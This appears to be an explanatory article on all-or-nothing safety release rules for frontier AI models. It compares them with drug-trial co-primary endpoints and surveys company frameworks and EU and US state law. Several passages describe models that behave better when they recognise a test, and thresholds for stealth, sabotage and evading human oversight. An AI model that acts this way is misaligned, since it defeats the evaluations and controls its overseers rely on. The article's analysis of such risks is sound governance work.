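# Requiring an AI model to pass every safety criterion before release

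## What an all-must-pass release rule is

An all-must-pass rule permits the release of an AI model only if the model meets every safety requirement, or criterion, on a list. One failure stops the release, however good the other results are. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what must be in place before release. Many of these frameworks work roughly this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counts twelve companies with such a framework, nine of which state conditions for halting a deployment. Drug regulators have long applied the same kind of rule to medicines that have to work on more than one feature of a disease.

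### One model under three rules

A hypothetical developer tests its model for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and unauthorised action, which means doing things its operators have not permitted. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a similar list of dangers common to its members' frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).) The developer converts each result into a safety score out of 100 and sets the pass mark at 70. The model scores 90 on biological weapons, 85 on cyberattacks and 50 on unauthorised action.

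Under an all-must-pass rule, the developer holds the model back, and would do so even if the two good scores were perfect. An any-one-suffices rule lets the developer release it, and testing could have stopped after the first result. Under a trade-off rule, where strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, the decision depends on the weights. The plain average is 75, so the developer releases the model. If unauthorised action counts for half the total and the other two dangers for a quarter each, the average drops to 68.75 and the developer holds the model back. Someone has to choose and defend those weights, and assume that a point of biological safety is comparable to a point of cyber safety.

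The technical names are conjunctive, disjunctive and compensatory. These terms are common in the assessment of people. AEA365, the blog of the American Evaluation Association, defines them for schools that score their teachers on several measures. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* (Dickson, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) labels the corresponding claims in clinical trials AND, OR and AVERAGE.

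The any-one-suffices rule can apply within a single criterion, though nobody would use it for a whole release decision. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without measures to reduce it. Developers reduce the risk by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring use, and restricting access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting "if-then commitments", under which a developer puts stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold. A model can therefore meet the biological criterion either by falling short of the threshold or by having adequate safeguards above it.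 Under the full rule, a model must meet the criterion for every danger, but it can meet each one in either way.

The two ways of passing rest on different evidence. If the invented model scored 90 on biological weapons because it has little knowledge of biology, the score is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to draw out what the model can do. If it scored 85 on cyberattacks because a good classifier blocks its strong hacking ability, the score depends on how well the classifier works and holds only while the classifier is in place.

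An all-must-pass rule also doesn't determine how strict each criterion is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes developers' thresholds as often incomparable or impossible to audit. Two companies can both truthfully report that their models passed every criterion after holding them to quite different standards.

### The two wrong decisions

A developer can make two errors when deciding whether to release a model. A false clearance is releasing a model that actually fails at least one criterion, and a false rejection is holding back a model that actually meets them all. Test results can differ from the truth because a test only samples a model's behaviour. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates, observes that the convention of requiring every test to pass guards against false clearance but ignores false rejection.

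The following example introduces the statistical terms for these errors. Suppose the criterion is that the model oversteps its permissions in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. This rate is the margin, the largest shortfall the developer has agreed in advance to tolerate. The developer runs 300 randomly chosen tasks and passes the model only if it doesn't overstep in any of them.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the tester tries to refute, here that the model oversteps in at least 1% of tasks. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means passing an unfit model. The significance level is the highest chance of that error that the tester will accept. This test meets a 5% level, because a model that oversteps in exactly 1% of tasks has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of completing 300 tasks without overstepping.

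Now suppose a good model oversteps once in 1,000 tasks. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 tasks without overstepping. This is the test's power, the chance that it passes a model that deserves to pass. In the other 26% of cases, the developer fails the model, which is a type II error. A stricter test makes type I errors less likely but type II errors more likely. If the developer requires 460 clean tasks instead of 300, the chance of a type I error falls below 1%, but the power also falls, to 63%.

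Type I error corresponds to false clearance only because the null hypothesis here is that the model is unfit. If a tester instead started from the null hypothesis that the model is safe and looked for proof that it isn't, the error labels would swap, and the tester could pass almost any model by testing very little. A failed test also does not prove that a model is dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) likewise notes that a drug trial may fail to refute the null hypothesis merely because it was too small.

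The 5% is the share of unfit models that pass, and people easily mistake it for the share of passing models that are unfit. Suppose a developer puts 100 candidate versions through the 300-task test, of which 10 are fit and overstep once in 1,000 tasks, and 90 are unfit and overstep once in 100. On average, about 7 of the fit versions and between 4 and 5 of the unfit ones pass, so more than a third of the versions that pass are unfit. Pollanen calls the share of passing models that are acceptable the precision of the gate, and it depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the test.

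### Co-primary endpoints

An endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in a clinical trial to judge a treatment. Endpoints are co-primary when a trial succeeds only if the drug succeeds on all of them. The FDA reserves the term for diseases with two or more features so important that it will not consider a drug effective unless the drug works on each. Its example is migraine, in which attacks typically bring nausea or sensitivity to light or sound along with the headache. Under *Migraine* (2018), the FDA's guidance on drugs for acute attacks, an effect on pain alone is not enough for approval. The agency prefers that a company show that more patients are free of pain two hours after the dose on the drug than on placebo, and that more are also free of the other symptom they had named as most bothersome. Earlier approvals rested on four co-primary endpoints (pain, nausea, sensitivity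 to light, and sensitivity to sound), and the agency still accepts that design.

The reason for requiring a drug to meet every criterion differs by disease. A migraine drug that stops the headache but leaves the patient vomiting and unable to bear light has not treated the attack. In Alzheimer's disease, trials in patients with overt dementia have had to show a benefit on both cognitive tests and daily functioning. The FDA's draft guidance *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) explains that the agency wanted a functional benefit because cognitive tests can detect changes too small to matter in a patient's life, and a cognitive benefit because daily functioning can improve when some other illness does.

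Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007), in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a report by a team of drug-industry statisticians and clinicians, write the joint claim out formally. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on stand for the drug's true advantage over placebo on each endpoint, then:

- null hypothesis: Δ is zero or less for at least one endpoint;
- alternative: Δ is above zero for every endpoint.

An all-must-pass release rule takes "the model fails at least one criterion" as its null hypothesis. Offen and colleagues add a test of whether a drug trial's endpoints belong together as co-primary, which is to imagine swapping the results of two endpoints, one strong and one borderline. If clinicians would judge the drug differently after the swap, the endpoints are not equally important and the list should be reconsidered.

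Co-primary endpoints, all of which a trial must meet, differ from "alternative" endpoints, where success on any one is enough. The FDA's example of the latter is a burn treatment that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. Either benefit would be worthwhile, and nobody knows beforehand which to expect.

The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on the same data. Dickson and colleagues give a hypothetical drug trial with three endpoints whose p-values are 0.049, 0.090 and 0.090. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true; by convention, 0.05 or less counts as success.) The drug fails a co-primary test, which requires all three endpoints to succeed, but passes a test on the average effect, with a p-value of 0.021. Dickson and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Pentara, favour the averaging test. Their case is reasonable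 for the drugs they have in mind, because if a treatment slows the whole disease, three weak results in the same direction are evidence of one underlying effect. Separate dangers from an AI model need not share a cause, and reassuring results on biology do not make a worrying result on unauthorised action more likely to be a fluke.

Co-primary endpoints also differ from AI criteria in that they are mostly benefits a company has to prove present, while AI criteria are harms a developer has to prove small. Medicine does have all-must-pass rules for harms, and one of them is closer to the AI rule than the migraine trial is. Offen and colleagues cite a 2004 draft international guideline on drugs that might disturb the heart's rhythm, which required the drug's effect on a particular interval in the heartbeat to stay within a preset margin at every time point measured.

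### What "several criteria" can mean

"The model must pass all its tests" covers at least three situations, and the right way to combine results differs among them.

When the tests measure different requirements and each is mandatory, all-must-pass is the right rule. For example, a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks does not reduce the risk from biological weapons, so passing one test cannot make up for failing the other.

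The tests may instead be repeated measurements of one requirement, such as twenty benchmarks that all measure help with cyberattacks. Even a good model will sometimes fail one, so Pollanen recommends asking how many of the tests a model should pass. In one of his worked cases, each test wrongly fails 5% of good models and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, and the tests' errors are independent. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 then keeps practically every good model, and more than 99% of the models that pass are acceptable. Requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of the good models, for almost no gain in reliability. These results get much worse when the tests share their errors. Pollanen limits this leniency to tests of the same criterion and says that requirements that are mandatory in their own right belong in separate pass-all checks.

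Repeated measurement alone does not determine which situation applies. Under the heart-rhythm guideline, researchers measured the same interval repeatedly, but the drug had to pass every time because a drug's effect rises and falls over the hours and could cause harm at any time point.

Finally, the tests may cover successive steps of one route to harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers map pathways from a model to a severe outcome. For a biological weapon, the steps might be choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing it and releasing it. An attacker has to complete every step, so a defender needs to block only one, provided the attacker has no other way past it. In a passage that METR reprints, Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning to define its thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths.

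Trade-offs between steps also make sense along a single route to harm. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of three steps, given success so far, the whole attempt succeeds one time in eight. Halving the chance at any one step halves the total. A developer who demanded a pass at every step would hold back models for explaining things that any textbook explains. But most dangers have more than one route, and blocking one leaves the others open, so the all-must-pass requirement still applies across routes, each of which has to be blocked at some step.

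In practice, it is hard to tell which situation a list describes. A developer who excuses a failed test because "the others were fine" is treating it as a repeat or a step. If the test was a separate requirement, the developer has granted a waiver, which is a decision to release despite an unmet criterion, even if no one calls it that.

### What "independent" can mean

Two tests can be independent in three senses. They can cover different subjects, such as virology and network intrusion. They can be statistically independent, meaning that an error on one makes an error on the other neither more nor less likely. Or different people can judge them, such as the developer's own staff and an outside laboratory.

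We can multiply the checks' miss rates only if the checks are independent in the statistical sense. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unfit models. An unfit model gets past both 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they miss exactly the same models, because the second check then catches nothing that the first missed.

Criteria that cover different subjects can still have related errors. A model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested will look safer than it is on both biology and hacking, and one faulty classifier can weaken the safeguards for both. In medicine, regulators pick co-primary endpoints because they capture distinct features of a disease, yet Offen and colleagues report correlations between endpoints from as low as 0.2 to as high as 0.8, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Errors can also be related when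 different organizations do the testing. An outside laboratory that runs the developer's own benchmark will reproduce any flaws in it, though the laboratory may well be harder to pressure.

The statistical kind has to be measured among models of the same true standing, so Pollanen defines his correlation separately within the acceptable and the unacceptable models. In a mixed group, the results of any two decent tests are correlated even when their errors are unrelated, because good models pass most tests and bad models fail most. To estimate Pollanen's correlation, a developer first needs a collection of models whose true standing is already known.

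## How developers' frameworks and the law combine criteria

Most frontier safety frameworks apply the either/or test of low capability or adequate safeguards to each danger on a list, so their release rules share one logical form. Let C mean that the model has reached the capability threshold for a danger, and S that the safeguards against it are adequate. The developer may release the model if:

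- for every danger, (not C) or S.

A model must pass for every danger, and it passes for each one if it is below that danger's threshold or has adequate safeguards. If a model has reached the thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but not the one for automating AI research, its developer needs adequate safeguards against biological and cyber misuse but none against automated research.

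A mistake about C is more serious when it places a model below a threshold than when it places one above. If a model is wrongly placed below the threshold, the formula requires no safeguards, so the developer never has to test any. The opposite mistake leads the developer to build some safeguards that the model did not need.

### What counts as adequate safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the bare formula. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks three dangers in it: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" when it brings a meaningful risk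 of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The rule for deployment is:

- for each of the three dangers, the model is below High, or its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI applies the same test earlier to a Critical model, requiring sufficient safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. When it published the framework in April 2025, OpenAI had not yet determined which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, and it committed to halt development of such a model until it had.

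That question became pressing in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI reported early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, in a post titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the framework, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

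In OpenAI's framework, "adequate safeguards" means a short list of requirements that varies with the danger. For a model that is High on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. For a model that is High on cyberattacks, it adds safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, which apply when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The specific guideline for High self-improvement includes only the security controls.

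Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers the models of Google DeepMind, has a more elaborate S. Google considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale where the stakes are high; and a combined area of AI research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which an unprotected model could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. For each danger of misuse, Google accepts the risk of an external release if:

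- the model has reached no capability level for that danger; or
- the deployment safeguards have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and the security of the model's weights is adequate.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Google therefore needs good security as well as safeguards such as refusal training and classifiers, which are of little use without it.

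The security half can be met in any of three ways. Google may count security as adequate if it reaches the level recommended for that capability, if Google judges it adequate on other grounds (for example, it matches what other companies apply to similar models), or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The third is a trade-off rule, because it lets a benefit make up for missing security. It applies when the developer releases the weights openly, which leaves no security to assess.

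The deployment half also involves trade-offs. In judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse. A small private release can therefore pass with weaker safeguards than a public one. OpenAI also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Neither company lets a good result on biology offset a bad one on hacking, but both allow a good deal of offsetting when they judge each danger. The rules are therefore less rigid than the requirement to pass every criterion suggests.

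Google also accepts a third way of passing for one threshold, "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the tracked level when it could get around basic oversight and use what it learns about its own surroundings. Google may still accept the risk, perhaps even with few external safeguards, if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous. OpenAI similarly counts evidence that a model consistently acts on human values among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. Evidence about a model's inclinations is harder to trust than evidence about a classifier, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

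None of these formulas has to be reapplied at every release. OpenAI applies its rule to new frontier models and to any change that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards report does not cover. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and reassesses later versions only when an increase in capability could undermine the earlier reasoning. It may also skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers. A developer can therefore release many small updates on the basis of one old finding, unless it notices that together they have changed the model enough to need a new assessment.

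### Anthropic's rule for itself and its rule for the industry

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to have an either/or rule much like OpenAI's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep risks below acceptable levels. A model met this rule if it was not capable of such harm or if the measures were in place. From October 2024 Anthropic also required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so failing to find a dangerous ability was not sufficient.

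That half of the rule became hard to satisfy as the models improved. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work. In the formula's terms, Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on "not C" alone, so it gave part of an argument for S.

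Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with a rewritten one. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its central table has four thresholds:

- significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
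- AI systems that have enough access and autonomy, in high-stakes settings, that sabotage by them could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe;
- automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in fields such as AI itself.

Next to each threshold Anthropic sets out what it plans to do as a company and, in a separate column, what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations keep the old logical form:

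- for each of the four thresholds, a developer's AI systems have not reached it, or the developer can make a "strong argument" that it has contained the corresponding risk.

For known kinds of weapons, the argument has to show that using the product or stealing the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For automated research, the argument has three necessary parts, covering outside users (including teams backed by the strongest states), the company's own insiders (up to the chief executive), and the models themselves.

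Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its own plans are therefore more modest. It expects to keep meeting the recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned systems, but does not guarantee this. For new kinds of weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong as its current ones and cover a wider range of uses. For automated research, it lists projects such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development inside the company.

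Anthropic's release decisions now centre on its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is a trade-off rule because it weighs total benefit against total risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It requires strong arguments of itself only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

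Version 3.4 therefore combines an all-must-pass rule that Anthropic would like everyone to follow with a looser rule for its own releases. A looser rule does not necessarily lead to less cautious conduct. Under the policy, Anthropic can still pause when no commitment requires it to, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But outsiders cannot check a discretionary pause against a rule, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

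The table also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, though OpenAI, Google and Meta all include one. Under an all-must-pass rule, a danger that is not on the list of criteria cannot block a release, however large it is.

### Where the "all" sits inside a threshold

So far C has stood for a single fact, but companies define many thresholds through several abilities joined with "and" or "or". The choice between "and" and "or" can matter more than the outer formula.

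A rule that counts a model as dangerous if it has ability A *or* ability B is stricter than one that requires both. Under the first rule, a developer can clear the model only by showing that it has neither ability. Under the second, showing that it lacks one of them is enough. Logicians call this switch between "or" and "and" De Morgan's law.

Suppose four abilities can contribute to a danger. A model may have or lack each one, so there are 16 possible profiles. If the danger counts only when all four abilities are present (an "and" definition), one profile reaches the threshold. If any one ability is enough (an "or" definition), 15 do. Testing errors make the difference larger. Suppose each test misses an ability 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and a model has all four abilities. The developer will find all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so under the "and" definition it will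 wrongly place the model below the threshold in about a third of cases. Under the "or" definition it will do so only if all four tests miss, which happens 1 time in 10,000.

OpenAI uses "or" in four of its six thresholds. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The "or" is strict because OpenAI has to rule out both conditions to place a model below Critical. But the first condition is more lenient because it joins several requirements with "and". The model must produce attacks "of all severity levels", in "many" hardened systems, with no human intervention. A model that could do this in only a handful of systems, or that needed an occasional hint, would not meet that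 condition.

Google tends to combine criteria with "and". Each of its critical capability levels is a minimal set of capabilities, so a model that lacks any one of them has not reached the level. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness likewise requires enough of both abilities. However, a model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Doubt therefore counts towards reaching the level, which it would not do if the threshold required a demonstrated ability.

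Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses both "or" and "and". A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, *or* if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Acceleration counts only if the rate of progress has doubled *and* automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, in such a way that even greater acceleration seems likely. The July 2026 revision clarified that if AI tools speed up research a great deal but other causes slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays level, the model has not reached the threshold through acceleration. It could still reach the threshold by being able to replace the staff.

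Meta, the owner of Facebook, has changed its connective. Its first framework, of February 2025, reportedly counted a danger only when a model had every ability needed for a given "threat scenario", which is Meta's term for a description of how a model could help bring about a catastrophe. That is the lenient form. The current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, does not keep it as the trigger. A model now reaches the High threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, and Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in the outcome. The rule for deployment is:

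- for every threat scenario, the model could not substantially contribute to it, or Meta has put in place and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to the level of a model that could not.

Meta lists twelve such scenarios: three for cyberattacks, five for chemical and biological weapons, and four for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. A model counts as "moderate or lower" risk without safeguards only if none of the twelve applies to it.

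Version 2 keeps traces of the older approach. Meta's glossary still describes enabling capabilities as essential to a scenario, and a model that lacks an essential capability could not carry out the scenario alone. It could still be a material factor if the attacker supplies what is missing. Most of the tests follow the stricter reading. A model that does well enough in any one category of simple hacking challenges has to take harder tests, including one of whether it can automate any single step of an attack that currently holds attackers back. But one of Meta's examples of a result that would establish High risk is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. A model that managed every stage except the last would fail that test, and so would look safer than it is in the hands of an attacker who can complete the last stage. How strict version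 2 is in practice will depend on which of these tests Meta relies on.

However, version 2 permits Meta to proceed with sufficient safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, whereas the first version required it to stop development or withhold release.

### Numbers and judgements

Elon Musk's company xAI wrote numbers directly into its release rule. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company may deploy a model if:

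- the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons; and
- it is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as its belief.

This rule requires a model to pass every criterion, without the usual "or". The two limits are the same however capable the model is, so a weak model that answered one restricted query in ten would fail even if its answers were useless to an attacker, while a very strong model that answered one in twenty-five would pass even though each answer might be very useful.

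Such a rule is useful because anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets it, but it can still be lenient. A limit of 1 in 20 applies to each query, not to each attacker. If every rephrasing of a request had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 versions would get at least one answer 64% of the time. The limit on dishonesty would allow a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100.

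Other companies publish numbers too, but use most of them for narrower purposes.

| Company | Published figure | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | One of two ways to reach Critical self-improvement |
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice the earlier rate | Part of the threshold for automated research |
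| Meta | 75% success, with ten attempts allowed, in any category of simple hacking challenges | Whether a model needs harder tests; until it has taken them, Meta rates it High |
| Meta | At least 80% refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% under every attack in a typical set | Whether biological safeguards are adequate (an illustrative example) |
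| Meta | At least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment | Whether a model's tendencies are acceptable once it has certain abilities (an illustrative example) |

How a company counts successes can make a limit much stricter or looser than it looks. Under Meta's 75% limit for hacking, a model gets credit for a challenge if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard, a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts reaches 75%. The limit therefore catches models that are fairly weak at hacking, which suits a test meant to decide which models need a closer look.

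Meta's BioTIER figures are much more permissive, allowing unsafe answers to one in five ordinary questions and to three in five when the questioner uses a known attack method. Meta may set stricter limits where the capabilities or the deployment are riskier, and it also considers other evidence. Even so, a safeguard that fails on three attempts out of five would be a weak defence against a determined person. These figures aren't directly comparable with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, because the two companies use different questions. The MASK limits are easier to compare. If Meta's 40% is the share of cases without a lie, Meta would tolerate dishonesty in up to 60% of cases, while xAI's limit is 50%.

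OpenAI, Google and Anthropic base release decisions on terms that require judgement, such as safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risks, an "acceptable" remaining risk, or a "strong argument". OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but it calls them indicative and also uses what it calls holistic judgment to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google gives no numerical pass marks for its capability levels and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Despite its figures, Meta leaves the final decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. At all four companies, the people who decide whether a criterion is met work for the developer that wants to release the model.

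Developers have some reasons to rely on judgement. Anthropic moved away from tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be triggered well before a model reached the real point of concern, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It later found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models that did not exist yet. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction for training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It hopes this documentation will develop into full safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Google already requires a safety case for models that reach a critical capability level.

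A developer can stretch a criterion that depends on its own judgement. If it has committed only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it can decide, after seeing the results and with a launch date approaching, that a measured 7% is sufficient, and nobody outside can show that it broke its rule, as they could if it had committed to a 5% limit. A middle course seems possible, in which the company argues freely about the overall risk but sets a few limits beforehand that no argument can override. Meta's illustrative thresholds are a step towards this, though Meta describes the ones for loss of control as subject to revision and as one input to a holistic assessment.

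### What the law adds

The European Union comes closest to making an all-must-pass rule a legal matter. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which are roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act sets no pass marks for them. The release condition is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company that has signed may go ahead with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if:

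- every systemic risk that the company has identified is acceptable, and the overall systemic risk is acceptable.

The condition on overall risk can block a model that passes every individual criterion. Suppose a model carries four separate risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the company accepts each risk up to that level. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1 in 250, so a company with an overall limit of 1 in 500 would have to hold the model back. A formula that checks risks only one at a time, as OpenAI's does, cannot produce this result. Anthropic does include an overall assessment in its Risk Reports.

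Signatories of the Code must also consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This limits what a company can gain by leaving a danger off its own list. Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, and OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, but both companies signed the Code and so must assess cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under it.

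Under the Code, developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must include a margin of safety and justify the criteria, but no authority approves the model before release. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

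American state laws work mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards when deciding on a release. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law sets no risk threshold that models must meet and does not require an official to approve a release.

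California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes whatever release rule the company has written legally binding. A standard such as "sufficiently minimize" is much harder to breach than one such as "fewer than 1 in 20", which a court can check against test results, so this transparency law may reward vagueness on this point. The framework that binds a company is also not necessarily its best-known one. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

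New York nearly adopted a real release condition. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with an agreement to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a summary by the news site The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

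Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's word alone. But this check doesn't determine whether a model is safe enough to release, and an annual audit will often come after the release in question.

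Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that legislation include risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and a way to govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. Such a law would regulate Amodei's own company. Until a legislature adopts something like these proposals, developers in the United States both write the criteria for release and decide whether their models have met them.

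## What it takes to show that one criterion is met

Whoever judges a criterion, whether a developer or an outside auditor, has to decide what to conclude when the evidence is thin. The judge can presume danger and fail the model until a test shows that the harm is below the margin, or presume safety and pass the model until a test finds something wrong. Both presumptions lead to the same verdict on almost any model when the test is very large, but they can lead to opposite verdicts when it is small.

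### Two burdens of proof

The earlier criterion allows a model to overstep its permissions in fewer than 1% of tasks. A developer might run 50 tasks to test a model that actually oversteps them in 5%.

If the developer presumes the model is safe and tests at the 5% significance level, it needs three failures to call the model unsafe, because a model exactly at the 1% margin would fail at least twice about 9% of the time. The model in this example, which fails at five times the margin, has a 54% chance of failing two times or fewer, so it will probably pass. If the developer runs only 10 tasks, it needs two failures and the model passes 91% of the time, and if it runs none, the model always passes.

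If the developer presumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, no model can pass on 50 tasks. A model with a failure rate right at the 1% margin would complete all 50 without a failure 61% of the time, so even a perfect result is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is below the margin. The developer has to test on more tasks or hold the model back.

A rule that a model "must be below the threshold" does not specify whether the model is presumed dangerous or safe until shown otherwise. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required a positive case for safety, a model was presumed dangerous. The same is true under Google's "cannot rule out" wording for stealth.

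Presuming that a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise only works if the criterion allows some harm, since no finite test can show that a harm never happens. Someone has to choose how much harm is acceptable, and drug regulators have experience setting such limits as numbers.

### Margins and the diabetes drugs

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new treatment is worse than its comparison by more than a fixed margin. An equivalence test checks whether the two differ by less than the margin in either direction. In both, researchers have to prove that the difference is small, and failing to find a difference does not count as proof.

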